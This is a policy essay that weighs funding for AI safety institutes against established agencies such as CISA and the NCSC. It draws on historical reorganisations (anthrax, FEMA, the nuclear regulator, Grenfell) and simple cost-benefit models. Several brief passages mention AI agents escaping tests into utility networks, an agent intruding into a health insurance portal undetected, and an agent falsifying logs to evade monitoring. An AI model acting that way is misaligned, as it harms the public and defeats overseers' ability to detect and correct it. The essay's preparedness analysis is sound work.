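Repairing PHP depended on people outside both AI safety research bodies and public safety agencies. According to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), a small team of maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. They may have underestimated how serious it was or may have lacked the time to deal with it, and in either case better detection would not have been enough. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further flaw that made a similar attack possible again. Funding more maintainers might do more against this kind of threat than giving the same money to AISI or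 CISA, although it would protect only the software those maintainers look after.

### How typical is cyber security?

Cyber security is probably one of the easier fields in which to turn a warning about an AI model into protection. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a flaw, and a software update can remove it from millions of machines within days. If testers instead found that a model could help someone make a dangerous biological virus, health agencies would need vaccines, laboratories and trained staff to protect people. These take years to build up, so money spent before the warning would matter more.

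The spring episode also happened while CISA's parent department had no budget and the government was in a legal battle with the company that made Mythos. In a calmer year, CISA might have had the model on the first day. From this episode alone, we can't separate the effect of the lost staff from the effects of the shutdown and the legal dispute.

There is also no good measure of how much harm the nine-week delay did. No known disaster happened in those weeks that CISA would have prevented with Mythos. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. AISI's results make it hard to dismiss Mythos's abilities, but they came from practice networks. An agency can also be badly unprepared for a threat that turns out to be smaller than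 expected.

### Who does what in Britain

In its April results, Britain's AISI directed worried organisations to an already established agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme helps them with basic protections such as regular updates and control over who can log in. The NCSC already recommended these precautions, so AISI's results mainly gave people a stronger reason to take them.

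On 12 October, ministers set out a fuller division of work in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI tests the latest models. The NCSC, AISI and the department responsible for cyber policy will work out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. Three ministers will lead the use of advanced AI to find weaknesses in the government's systems.

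| Task | AISI | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | Leads | Can use the results |
| Advice to organisations on protecting themselves | Explains what models can do | Leads |
| Planning for incidents with AI agents | Shares the work | Shares the work |

Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in the government's systems. A central monitoring service had also helped to cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). If attackers needed ten days to exploit a weakness, a department that took 50 days to fix it would be exposed for 40 days, while one that took eight would fix it in time. People who repair systems provide this kind of protection, with AI as one of their tools, and they don't need early access to an unreleased model to do so.

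The shared task is the least settled. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a water company's network. The NCSC's staff would know how to help the company contain the damage, and AISI's staff might be able to tell them what the agent was likely to do next. Neither body could order the developer to switch the agent off. Ministers have yet to decide whether the company should first call the NCSC, AISI or the new National Agentic Security Unit.

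Ministers may give this system more authority through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They are considering rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and for protecting hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, told Muncaster that reporting rules would achieve little unless companies also monitored their agents. An OpenAI agent had got into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the intrusion took months to detect and disclose. Even a three-day reporting deadline would not help the NCSC contain an attack that nobody had noticed.

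## What happened when governments reorganised for earlier threats?

Britain has divided its response to dangerous AI agents among an established cyber agency, a testing institute and a unit that ministers announced only in October. Governments faced similar choices over earlier threats. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US gave most of the new public health work to existing departments, but it moved its disaster agency into a large new department. In 1974 it had split its nuclear agency in two. Britain set up a building regulator inside an older safety agency and later took it out. Official inquiries usually follow failures, so these four cases probably make reorganisation look worse than it generally is.

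### Public health money after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Until then, separate teams had dealt with outbreaks, toxic exposures and disasters that overwhelmed hospitals, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*. After the attacks, Congress wanted the whole system to be ready for a deliberate attack, and it relied mainly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and on state and local health departments.

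On 10 January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bill for defence against bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, disease surveillance, better networks and extra hospital capacity. Much of the rest paid for research and for stockpiles of vaccines and medicines. Health departments had to share the $1.1 billion, about 38% of the announced total, with hospitals.

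The money did continue. CDC's main preparedness grant provided more than $9 billion from 2002 to about 2014, according to *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments*. That is roughly $700 million, or a little over $2 per American, each year.

### The smallpox campaign

The most ambitious project of those years was a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists had obtained the virus. States were to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, and then as many as 10 million more health and emergency workers, according to *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

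Only one state began on the official start date, 24 January 2003. Ten weeks later the states had reached about 6% of the target, and eight of them had given roughly half of the vaccinations. Reports of heart problems among the volunteers then deterred others. The campaign had almost ended within six months, after about 40,000 vaccinations, according to Relias Media's *IOM*.

Most health workers surveyed in 2002 had supported a limited programme and were willing to take part, according to the National Academies, whose Institute of Medicine reviewed the campaign in 2005. The reviewers criticised the government for never giving an explicit scientific and public health rationale. Brian Strom, who chaired the review, said the campaign had damaged the credibility of federal health officials and left it unclear how well prepared the country was (HealthDay, 2005).

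Local health officials complained at the time that smallpox work took nurses away from childhood immunisation and tuberculosis control. The injections alone can't have needed many staff, because 40,000 vaccinations at two staff hours each take 80,000 hours, about what 45 people work in a year. Planning probably took far more, because each state had to prepare for its share of the 500,000 and then for the millions who were supposed to follow. The complaints are credible, but they don't show how many children missed a vaccination, so the size of the loss is unknown.

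Using an established agency doesn't explain the failure very well. A new bioterrorism agency would have had the same vaccine, with the same side effects, and would still have needed local nurses to give it. Congress also waited until the end of April 2003, three months after the campaign began, to create a compensation scheme for people the vaccine harmed. And no case of smallpox appeared, so volunteers had less reason each month to accept the risk.

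### What the money left behind

The rest of the spending did more good. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began offering round-the-clock service. CDC expanded systems for tracing food poisoning, which is far more common than bioterrorism. In December 2001 North Carolina created seven regional teams, each serving an average of 12 local health departments. Small counties could then share specialists they could not have afforded alone.

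*Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports CDC's own assessment that all or nearly all health departments could mobilise staff in an emergency, plan with hospitals and doctors, and hand out vaccines and medicines, which was not the case before 2001. CDC awarded the grants, so it had some interest in reporting success, but these abilities are fairly concrete and an outsider could check them.

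CDC's preparedness funding for state and local departments then fell by more than 38% between fiscal 2005 and 2012, according to *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management*. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that the main grant fell 40% from its 2006 peak. Congress would have to raise the grant by two thirds to reverse a cut of that size.

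The same article links these cuts to the loss of more than 51,000 jobs at local health departments since 2008, but the cuts can explain only a small part of that loss. Even the whole grant, at $700 million a year, would have employed about 10,000 people at $70,000 each. The recession that began in late 2007 probably caused much more of the loss, because it reduced the state and local taxes that pay for most local health work. General capacity therefore rose with the bioterrorism money but later fell mostly for reasons unrelated to bioterrorism.

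### FEMA inside Homeland Security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was independent from 1979 until 2003, when it joined the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had created the department after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by combining 22 agencies. FEMA had about 2,500 permanent employees in a department of some 180,000, and the department's main concern was terrorism. Emergency managers soon complained that the department was taking FEMA apart. Others thought FEMA would benefit because the department's head could send it staff and equipment from elsewhere.

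Over four years, the agencies that made up the department awarded state and local authorities $11.3 billion for emergency preparedness, mainly against terrorism, the new priority, according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005). GAO's auditors said the department could not adequately assess what the money had achieved. Officials also moved grants for firefighters and emergency managers from FEMA to another office in the department, so FEMA lost influence over how states prepared for the disasters it would have to help with.

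Some of the $11.3 billion could also have helped communities prepare for floods and hurricanes. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) compared the abilities that communities need for terrorist attacks with those they need for natural disasters and accidents. The two were most alike in response and recovery, and differed most in prevention. A radio network that a city buys for a bomb attack will also work in a flood, but a team that investigates bomb plots can't prevent a hurricane. The department directed most of its grants for police, firefighters and ambulance crews towards terrorism, though GAO noted that communities could use the money for all hazards.

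Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. Many residents waited days for food, water or rescue. Some emergency managers blamed the delays on FEMA's move into a department that was busy with terrorism.

The inquiries were more cautious. David Walker, who ran GAO, told Congress in March 2006 that many of the lessons from Katrina resembled those from Hurricane Andrew, which devastated South Florida in 1992 (Walker (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina*). FEMA also responded poorly to Andrew, when it was still an independent agency. It improved greatly later in the 1990s under an experienced director, while still independent. Leadership may therefore have mattered more than FEMA's place in the government.

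Other causes were also unrelated to FEMA's position. Badly designed flood walls failed, and the mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone to leave only the day before the storm arrived. Officials had reason to expect such a disaster, since FEMA had paid for an exercise in 2004 that simulated a hurricane flooding the city. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the main disaster relief law already gave officials enough authority (DHS OIG, 2006). The inspector general also listed preparedness for all hazards as something the department still had to work towards, which suggests that the department had concentrated too much on terrorism.

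A Senate inquiry proposed abolishing FEMA and replacing it with a stronger body within the Department of Homeland Security. In October 2006 Congress instead kept FEMA in the department, returned most of its preparedness work and limited the department's power to take functions away again. Legislators evidently thought that FEMA's loss of functions had done harm, whether or not its move into the department had.

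### Why the US split its nuclear agency

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and make sure it was safe. By the late 1960s its safety staff worried that a large reactor might melt through its containment if it lost its cooling water and the emergency supply failed. They wanted an experimental reactor to study the problem. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC diverted money from that project, and from other safety research on existing designs, to develop the fast breeder, a new kind of reactor.

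That is the clearest evidence in these four cases of one task taking money from ordinary safety work, and it happened before the reorganisation. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the test was far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to hide the results from the public and even withheld them from its congressional oversight committee.

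The AEC had already tried to separate its two jobs internally. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), the AEC created a separate regulatory organisation in 1957, made it more independent in 1961, moved its director to another town in 1963 and gave it its own operating budget from 1971. None of this satisfied the critics, one of whom compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

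President Nixon wanted a new agency for another reason, which was to license nuclear plants faster after the oil embargo of 1973. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was therefore created partly because some people thought the AEC was too soft on the industry and partly because others thought it was too slow. President Ford signed the law creating the NRC on 11 October 1974, and it opened on 19 January 1975, along with a separate agency for energy research and development (Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*).

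### What the NRC gained and what it inherited

The new regulator had the final say on reactor safety, so officials who wanted more reactors could no longer easily overrule safety regulators. It also gained a large research programme and new duties concerning nuclear waste and the theft of nuclear materials. Funding for safety regulation did not fall in the reorganisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Annual Report 1975* gives the agency's budget as $148 million for fiscal 1975 and $222 million for fiscal 1976, with 2,199 staff at the end of 1975.

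The NRC also acted quickly when it had to. It was less than two weeks old when inspectors learned of hairline cracks in safety pipes at several plants. It ordered the operators of 23 reactors with similar pipes to inspect the pipes within 20 days. Yet in the same annual report, the NRC presents shorter licensing reviews as one of the year's main aims and celebrates that some construction had begun an average of seven months sooner than it otherwise would have.

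GAO's auditors had to judge the NRC after five years, and they called it "complacent". Four of the first five commissioners and most of the staff had worked for the AEC or advised it. The auditors thought it was too much to expect those employees to question rules they had written themselves, but the leaders could have questioned them and did not.

At a Virginia plant in 1976, NRC inspectors found at least 32 failures to meet construction standards. The agency combined these into 11 violations and fined the company $31,900. GAO calculated that the fine could have been from about $82,000 to $400,000. Several of the inspectors were surprised at how mild the penalty was.

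The NRC also received several thousand reports a year of unexpected events at nuclear plants, but nobody was responsible for putting them together. GAO criticised this in April 1978 and again in January 1979. In December 1978, the NRC told GAO that state and local emergency plans were not essential in deciding whether to let a plant operate.

About three months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactive iodine escaped. The NRC already had reports of similar malfunctions at other plants.

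The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put overall safety first. The NRC then made many of the changes it had resisted, without another split. It opened an office to analyse events at all plants, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened operator training and took emergency planning seriously.

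The separation also left the two agencies poorly coordinated. The new Department of Energy, which took over the other half of the old AEC, was planning how to dispose of nuclear waste, and the NRC would have to license the site. The NRC's staff made no effort to keep up with the department's plans until January 1979, when they found that the two programmes were diverging. By then the NRC was about two years behind in studying which kinds of rock might be suitable. It had also paid a contractor $513,000, largely for nothing, to read background material while it waited for a draft from the department.

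GAO blamed the NRC's problems more on poor leadership than on the splitting of the AEC. The NRC had five commissioners with equal votes, and none of its chairmen had used the extra authority Congress gave them in 1975. Its offices were scattered around Washington and three nearby towns. Four of the five commissioners broadly accepted GAO's criticisms, which makes the criticisms more credible. An undivided AEC might still have done worse than the NRC did.

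### The Building Safety Regulator

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread through cladding that should not have been on the building and killed 72 people. Local councils and private inspectors, whom developers could choose, had been responsible for checking such work. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, and ministers put a new Building Safety Regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the established workplace safety agency.

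The new regulator could draw on HSE's inspectors, lawyers and long experience of dangerous industries, but it had to do a job that HSE had never done. From October 2023, anyone building a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high needed the regulator's approval before starting, as did anyone planning major work on an existing block. The legal time limit for a decision on a new building was 12 weeks, but many applicants waited much longer.

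On 11 December 2025, a House of Lords committee called the Building Safety Regulator's delays "unacceptable" (Property Industry Eye's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*). The delays were adding to leaseholders' costs and threatening the government's target of 1.5 million homes by 2029. More seriously for a safety regulator, they were holding up the replacement of unsafe cladding, so residents were living with a known fire risk while the regulator checked the plans for removing it. The committee did not want to go back to the old system, and its chair, Baroness Taylor of Bolton, called the regulator "a necessary and welcome step" (City AM's *Building Safety Regulator delays 'unacceptable', say peers*).

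Even a small shortage of staff can cause long delays when nothing may start without approval. Suppose 100 applications arrive each month and the staff can decide 80. After a year, 240 are waiting, which is three months' work for the existing staff. Hiring enough people at that point to decide 100 a month would only keep the queue at 240.

In June 2025 ministers announced new leadership, more long-term investment and a special unit to process applications for the Building Safety Regulator. They also said it would move from HSE to a new body under the housing ministry, which it did early in 2026. The minister who presented the change to Parliament thanked HSE for its "invaluable leadership and experience" in setting up the regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)*, 2025). A senior official who had planned to retire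 that summer told the Lords committee that he had stayed on part-time to help with the transfer (UK Parliament).

The move was a response to the public inquiry into Grenfell as well as to the delays. The inquiry had recommended a single regulator for construction, and ministers presented the new body as a step towards it (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 3rd December 2025* (2025)). If approvals are faster now, the extra staff and the special unit may be the reason, since both were in place before the new body. In June 2026, the peer who opened a debate on the committee's report said the issues it raised were "still very relevant" (Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026)).

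HSE's position as host may have had little to do with the problem. Developers and the regulator were both learning new rules, many applications were incomplete, and fire engineers and experienced building inspectors were scarce. The regulator borrowed some of these specialists from councils and fire services, which probably reduced ordinary building checks in some places, but that would have happened wherever ministers had put the regulator. It is harder to say whether HSE's inspections of factories and building sites suffered.

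### How far AI resembles these cases

| Hazard | Who knew most about it | How fast it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Government scientists and doctors | Hardly at all |
| Hurricanes | Mostly public agencies | Slowly |
| Nuclear reactors | Government laboratories, manufacturers and power companies | Over years |
| Tall buildings | Builders, their suppliers and fire engineers | Over years |
| Advanced AI | Mostly a few private companies | Within months |

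The nuclear case is the closest to AI in where the government put its safety staff. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business, much as the AEC's safety staff belonged to an agency that promoted nuclear power. The AEC's history suggests that a separate office and budget inside such an agency may not be enough, and the NRC's suggests that even full independence may not be if the new body takes its staff and habits from the old one. An AI regulator that recruited mainly from AI companies could have the same trouble, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's employees to help certify the 737 MAX.

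But the American government knew a great deal about reactors. Its own laboratories found the cooling problem, and it already employed most of the experts the NRC needed. Nobody could create an AI regulator by dividing an existing agency in the same way, because most of the people who know how the leading models were trained work for the companies that trained them. A new AI body depends on those companies for that knowledge.

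The other big difference is speed. In 1975 the NRC hoped to decide within about 16 months of an application whether early work on a nuclear site could begin, down from about 20. That was reasonable for a plant that would run for decades. If the hacking tasks that AI models can complete keep doubling in length every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the tasks will be more than ten times longer after 16 months. A regulator that took that long would probably be approving a model its developer had already replaced.

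One of the NRC's early ideas might suit AI better. In 1975 its staff gave preliminary approval to three standard reactor designs so that they would not have to re-examine them at every site. Testing a general-purpose model once, before companies build it into hospital tools and cars, follows the same logic. This approach works less well if the developer changes the model every few weeks.

The Building Safety Regulator's delays are a warning for any law that requires companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. The queue might be shorter for AI, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, whereas many firms build and repair tall blocks of flats. But the shortage of specialists would be at least as bad. Delays left residents in danger while they waited for new cladding, and a delay in approving an AI model could also leave people in danger if the model were safer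 than the one it would replace.

FEMA's case is the most relevant to preparing for AI incidents. Hospital backups and Britain's new disease surveillance are like the city's radio network, which works in a flood as well as after a bomb attack. Tools for stopping a runaway AI agent are more like teams that investigate bomb plots. They may be essential, but they don't count as general preparation.

Smallpox resembles AI least as a hazard, because the virus was not changing and doctors had a vaccine that worked. The vaccination campaign is a closer parallel. Officials asked hundreds of thousands of people to accept the immediate drawbacks of vaccination because of a threat they had never seen, on evidence that was partly secret, and most declined. Hospitals and water companies may also decline officials' requests to prepare for AI agents if the only test results that would persuade them remain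 confidential.

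## How should a funder decide where the next pound goes?

A funder dividing money between a dedicated AI safety body and an established public safety agency has to weigh a certain cost now against harm that may never come. The funder can start by estimating the marginal value of each option, which is the harm that the next pound would prevent.

The next pound given to an agency can do far less good than the average pound already spent. Suppose an agency with a budget of £100 million has halved the yearly losses from some hazard, from £4 billion to £2 billion. Each pound has saved £20 on average. But its staff probably dealt with the easiest problems first, so another £10 million might save only £20 million, or £2 for each pound.

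A simple formula gives the benefit of extra money over a year:

*Yearly benefit = probability of harm × loss if the harm happens × proportional cut in risk*

The last term is a proportion of the existing risk. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.2% and the money cuts it by 1%, the chance falls to 0.198%.

### A certain loss and a possible catastrophe

The figures in this example are invented. An established agency deals with a hazard, such as online fraud, that is certain to cost the public £2 billion this year. Another £10 million would let its staff cut those losses by 1%, saving £20 million (1 × £2 billion × 0.01). A dedicated institute works to prevent a catastrophe that would cost £1 trillion, and the same £10 million would cut its probability by 1%. If that probability is 0.2% a year, the expected benefit is also £20 million (0.002 × £1 trillion × 0.01).

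The institute is the better buy if the probability is above 0.2% a year, or about 2% over ten years. Below that, the agency is the better buy. The table changes one guess at a time.

| Guess | Agency's benefit | Institute's benefit | Yearly probability at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, with a probability of 0.2% | £20m | £20m | 0.2% |
| The probability is 1% | £20m | £100m | 0.2% |
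| The catastrophe would cost £500 billion | £20m | £10m | 0.4% |
| The agency cuts its losses by 3% | £60m | £20m | 0.6% |
| The institute cuts the probability by only 0.1% | £20m | £2m | 2% |

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. The agency's managers can check their 1% against what happened after earlier budget increases. Nobody can make that check for the institute. People who argue about the probability of a catastrophe often forget that the last term is just as uncertain.

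It can therefore be worth paying for a better estimate. Suppose the probability is 0.4%, and giving the institute £10 million is equally likely to cut it by 1%, worth £40 million, or by 0.1%, worth £4 million. The average benefit is £22 million, slightly more than the agency's £20 million, so a funder who had to choose today would choose the institute. If a study revealed the true effect first, the funder could switch to the agency whenever the institute's effect was small, which would raise the average to £30 million. The study would be worth up to £8 million. No real study would be so conclusive, but tracking which of an institute's findings developers acted on, and whether their own staff would soon have found the same faults, would cost much less than that.

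A result from computer security gives a rough ceiling for spending on any one hazard. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection, and should often spend much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same limit to controls on AI agents. In the invented example, each hazard has an expected loss of £2 billion a year, so the ceiling for each is £740 million, which is too high to help a funder choose where to put £10 million.

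### When detection and response depend on each other

An institute may find a danger that only an agency can deal with, so the two bodies are not always rivals, as the example treats them. Suppose people can prevent a harm only if someone detects it and someone else then responds well. If the chance of detection is 0.2 and the chance of a good response is 0.8, the chance of preventing the harm is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Adding 0.1 to detection raises that to 0.24, while adding 0.1 to response raises it to only 0.18, because the response team is already good but seldom gets a warning.

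If detection is 0.8 and response is 0.2, the gains are reversed. The American cyber defence agency was closer to this position in April 2026, when testers had measured what the new hacking models could do but most of the agency's staff were not at work.

Cost can also reverse the answer. In the first case, improving response is worth a quarter as much as improving detection by the same amount, so response is the better use of money if it costs less than a quarter as much. Improving both by 0.1 gains 0.11, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains, because each makes the other more useful.

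The calculation changes again if either defence can stop the harm alone. A developer's safeguards might stop an AI agent from attacking a hospital, and if they fail, the hospital's backups might still prevent serious damage. If the safeguards work 20% of the time and the backups 80%, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Raising the safeguards' success rate to 30% would reduce that chance to 14%, while raising the backups' to 90% would reduce it to 8%.

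| How the defences fit together | Gain from raising 0.2 to 0.3 | Gain from raising 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both must work (a chain) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Either is enough (substitutes) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A funder should therefore improve the weaker part of a chain but, at equal cost, the stronger of two substitutes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, explains why using three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads across the world, and ensuring that some people survive and recover. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each layer fails, so halving any one of these halves the chance of extinction. In the example, better backups halve their chance of failure, from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas better safeguards cut theirs by only an eighth.

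Once the easy improvements to one layer run out, the next pound does more good in another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should usually cover all three layers, though a small one may do most good in a single layer. They leave open how to divide money between risks, and they don't model how the layers affect each other. For example, an AI agent that falsified its logs could evade the developer's monitoring and make it harder for the hospital to tell which backup was clean.

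Most real arrangements combine chains and substitutes. An institute's test and the developer's repair form a chain, because neither helps without the other. The hospital's backups are a substitute for that chain, so more testing is worth less than it seems if the backups already work well.

### How much should a country spend in total?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by reducing economic activity, which meant giving up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP). US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than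 annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

In Jones's model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on safety before a single moment of danger. Spending reduces the danger like this:

*Remaining risk = D × (1 − f) + D × f × e^(−kx)*

D is the risk if nobody spends anything, f is the share of it that money can remove, x is the amount spent and k is how effective the spending is. The risk that money can't remove stays the same however much is spent. The removable risk shrinks as spending rises, but each extra dollar removes less than the one before. People should keep spending until the next dollar would do them more good as consumption.

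| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1%, once | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m–$15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

In the model's baseline case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different parameter values, in which the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but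 zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high, even on his own assumptions. Spending a whole year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. In the baseline result, each person gives up about $134,000 over ten years for a risk reduction worth about $33,000. This is probably because the model counts ten years of lower consumption as though they were one.

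Counting all ten years and changing nothing else makes the best level of spending zero if the risk is 1% and about 8% of GDP if it is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So a very large total may still be justified, but only for people who think the risk is several times Jones's baseline.

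In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even at the low end of experts' estimates. But in their model, that payment removes the risk entirely and secures the very fast growth that safe AI might bring, and no institute or agency can offer either.

A funder who knows the right total still has to decide how to divide it. Jones uses one number for the effectiveness of all spending, but a funder choosing between an institute and an agency needs a separate number for each. His model also covers only extinction, so it leaves out the missed cancers and closed hospitals that established agencies try to prevent.

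The size of the total affects the mix, however. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, the total should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee, that would pay for almost 890,000 people. Far fewer people than that can evaluate advanced AI, so most of the money would have to go to things like vaccine factories, secure hospital networks and computing power. Someone who wants enormous budgets for AI safety should probably expect established agencies to spend a lot of the money.

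### Neglected problems

Donors often look for neglected problems, meaning those that receive little money relative to their importance, because the first money spent on a problem tends to do the most good. If each doubling of a budget brings the same benefit, an extra £10 million would do about 70 times as much good in a £10 million programme as in an equally important £1 billion programme.

Safety research looks neglected compared with the rest of AI research. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. But this figure isn't evidence that safety research is more neglected than hospital inspections or cyber defence.

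A small budget can also be a bad sign, since there may be no known way to spend more money well. Some projects achieve nothing until they are complete. A partly built high-security laboratory, for example, can't test any viruses. And almost any problem looks neglected if someone defines it narrowly enough. Research on deceptive AI agents and cyber security for village doctors' surgeries both receive little money compared with cyber security as a whole.

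Neglectedness is most useful for deciding what to look at first. A funder who can find out what the next £10 million would buy at each body should rely on that instead, and should check again after any large grant. AISI became less neglected after its October funding increase, while the equality regulator's budget had hardly changed in more than a decade.

### Urgency and keeping options open

Research that produces lasting knowledge protects people in every later year, so it is worth more if it comes early. Gan (2026) studied this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using a model of one AI company. The company starts by devoting half of its computing power to making its AI systems more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The danger rises with the systems' abilities until development ends after 18 months.

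In one version, the company has a 75% chance of catastrophe if it carries on as normal. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start, reduces that to 51%. In a version that begins at 25%, the chance falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario, not forecasts. The results depend on safety knowledge remaining useful as models improve, which is more plausible for a method of training honest models than for a test of a model that its developer will soon replace. Urgency is therefore a better argument for funding lasting research than for funding AI safety work in general.

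Early spending can also keep choices open. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise, gather information and create flexible powers now, but avoid heavy regulation until they know more. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and AI companies very little. Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to build this capacity, so waiting for certainty would leave too little time.

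The value of starting early depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a £10 million team set up now would prevent £500 million of harm, while one set up after the first incident would prevent £200 million. Starting early would then prevent an extra £300 million of harm. If the chance of the danger being real is 10%, the expected benefit of starting early is £30 million, about three times the team's cost. If the chance is 2%, the expected benefit is £6 million, which is less than the cost, so waiting is better.

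Winter and Bullock go further, claiming that if such powerful AI may arrive soon, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. This argument doesn't help a funder who can't afford everything, because supporters of the institute and of the agency could both use it.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if that proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such a law would work much sooner if AISI still had its testers when Parliament passed it, so keeping them preserves a valuable option. Established agencies preserve other options. A public health laboratory can work on whatever disease appears next, including one unrelated to AI, whereas a specialist in AI deception is harder to redeploy. A funder who is very unsure which danger will come first has a reason to pay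 for staff who can switch.

### Fairness to people whom AI harms now

The formula gives every pound of loss the same weight, whoever bears it. A family that wrongly loses £100 of child benefit probably suffers more than a bank that loses £100 to fraud. Suppose half of the agency's £20 million saving goes to people for whom each pound matters twice as much. The saving then counts as £30 million, and the institute matches it only if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.3% instead of 0.2%. But a catastrophe would hurt poor people too, so a fair funder would have to weight those losses in the same way.

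The funding choice need not be a conflict between the living and future generations, though some people see it as one. Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe in 2030 are already alive. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject one well-known argument from the welfare of future generations as a guide for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

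Harm that might happen is still different from harm that is happening to a particular person. The Uber Eats driver whose face the software didn't recognise had a legal right to fair treatment, whether or not enforcing it was the most efficient use of public money. A government could respect such rights by first paying to enforce its existing laws and then using the formula to divide the rest. In Britain, restoring the equality regulator's budget would cost about £9 million a year, so this rule would leave most of the money for other purposes.

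Bengio and colleagues write that dealing with present and future harms "is not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. For example, a system for reporting AI incidents could reveal both biased software and dangerous agents. But other work helps with only one kind of harm, so a funder still has to choose how to divide its money.

### What different funders can change

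A philanthropist and a legislature could be right to spend differently even if they agreed on every number in the formula. A philanthropist can fund unusual research long before ministers would take the risk, and can stop if it fails. Donors are also well placed to fund studies comparing how much harm different bodies prevent, since neither an institute nor an agency has much reason to publish evidence against itself. However, a legislature can give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory, which a donor cannot do.

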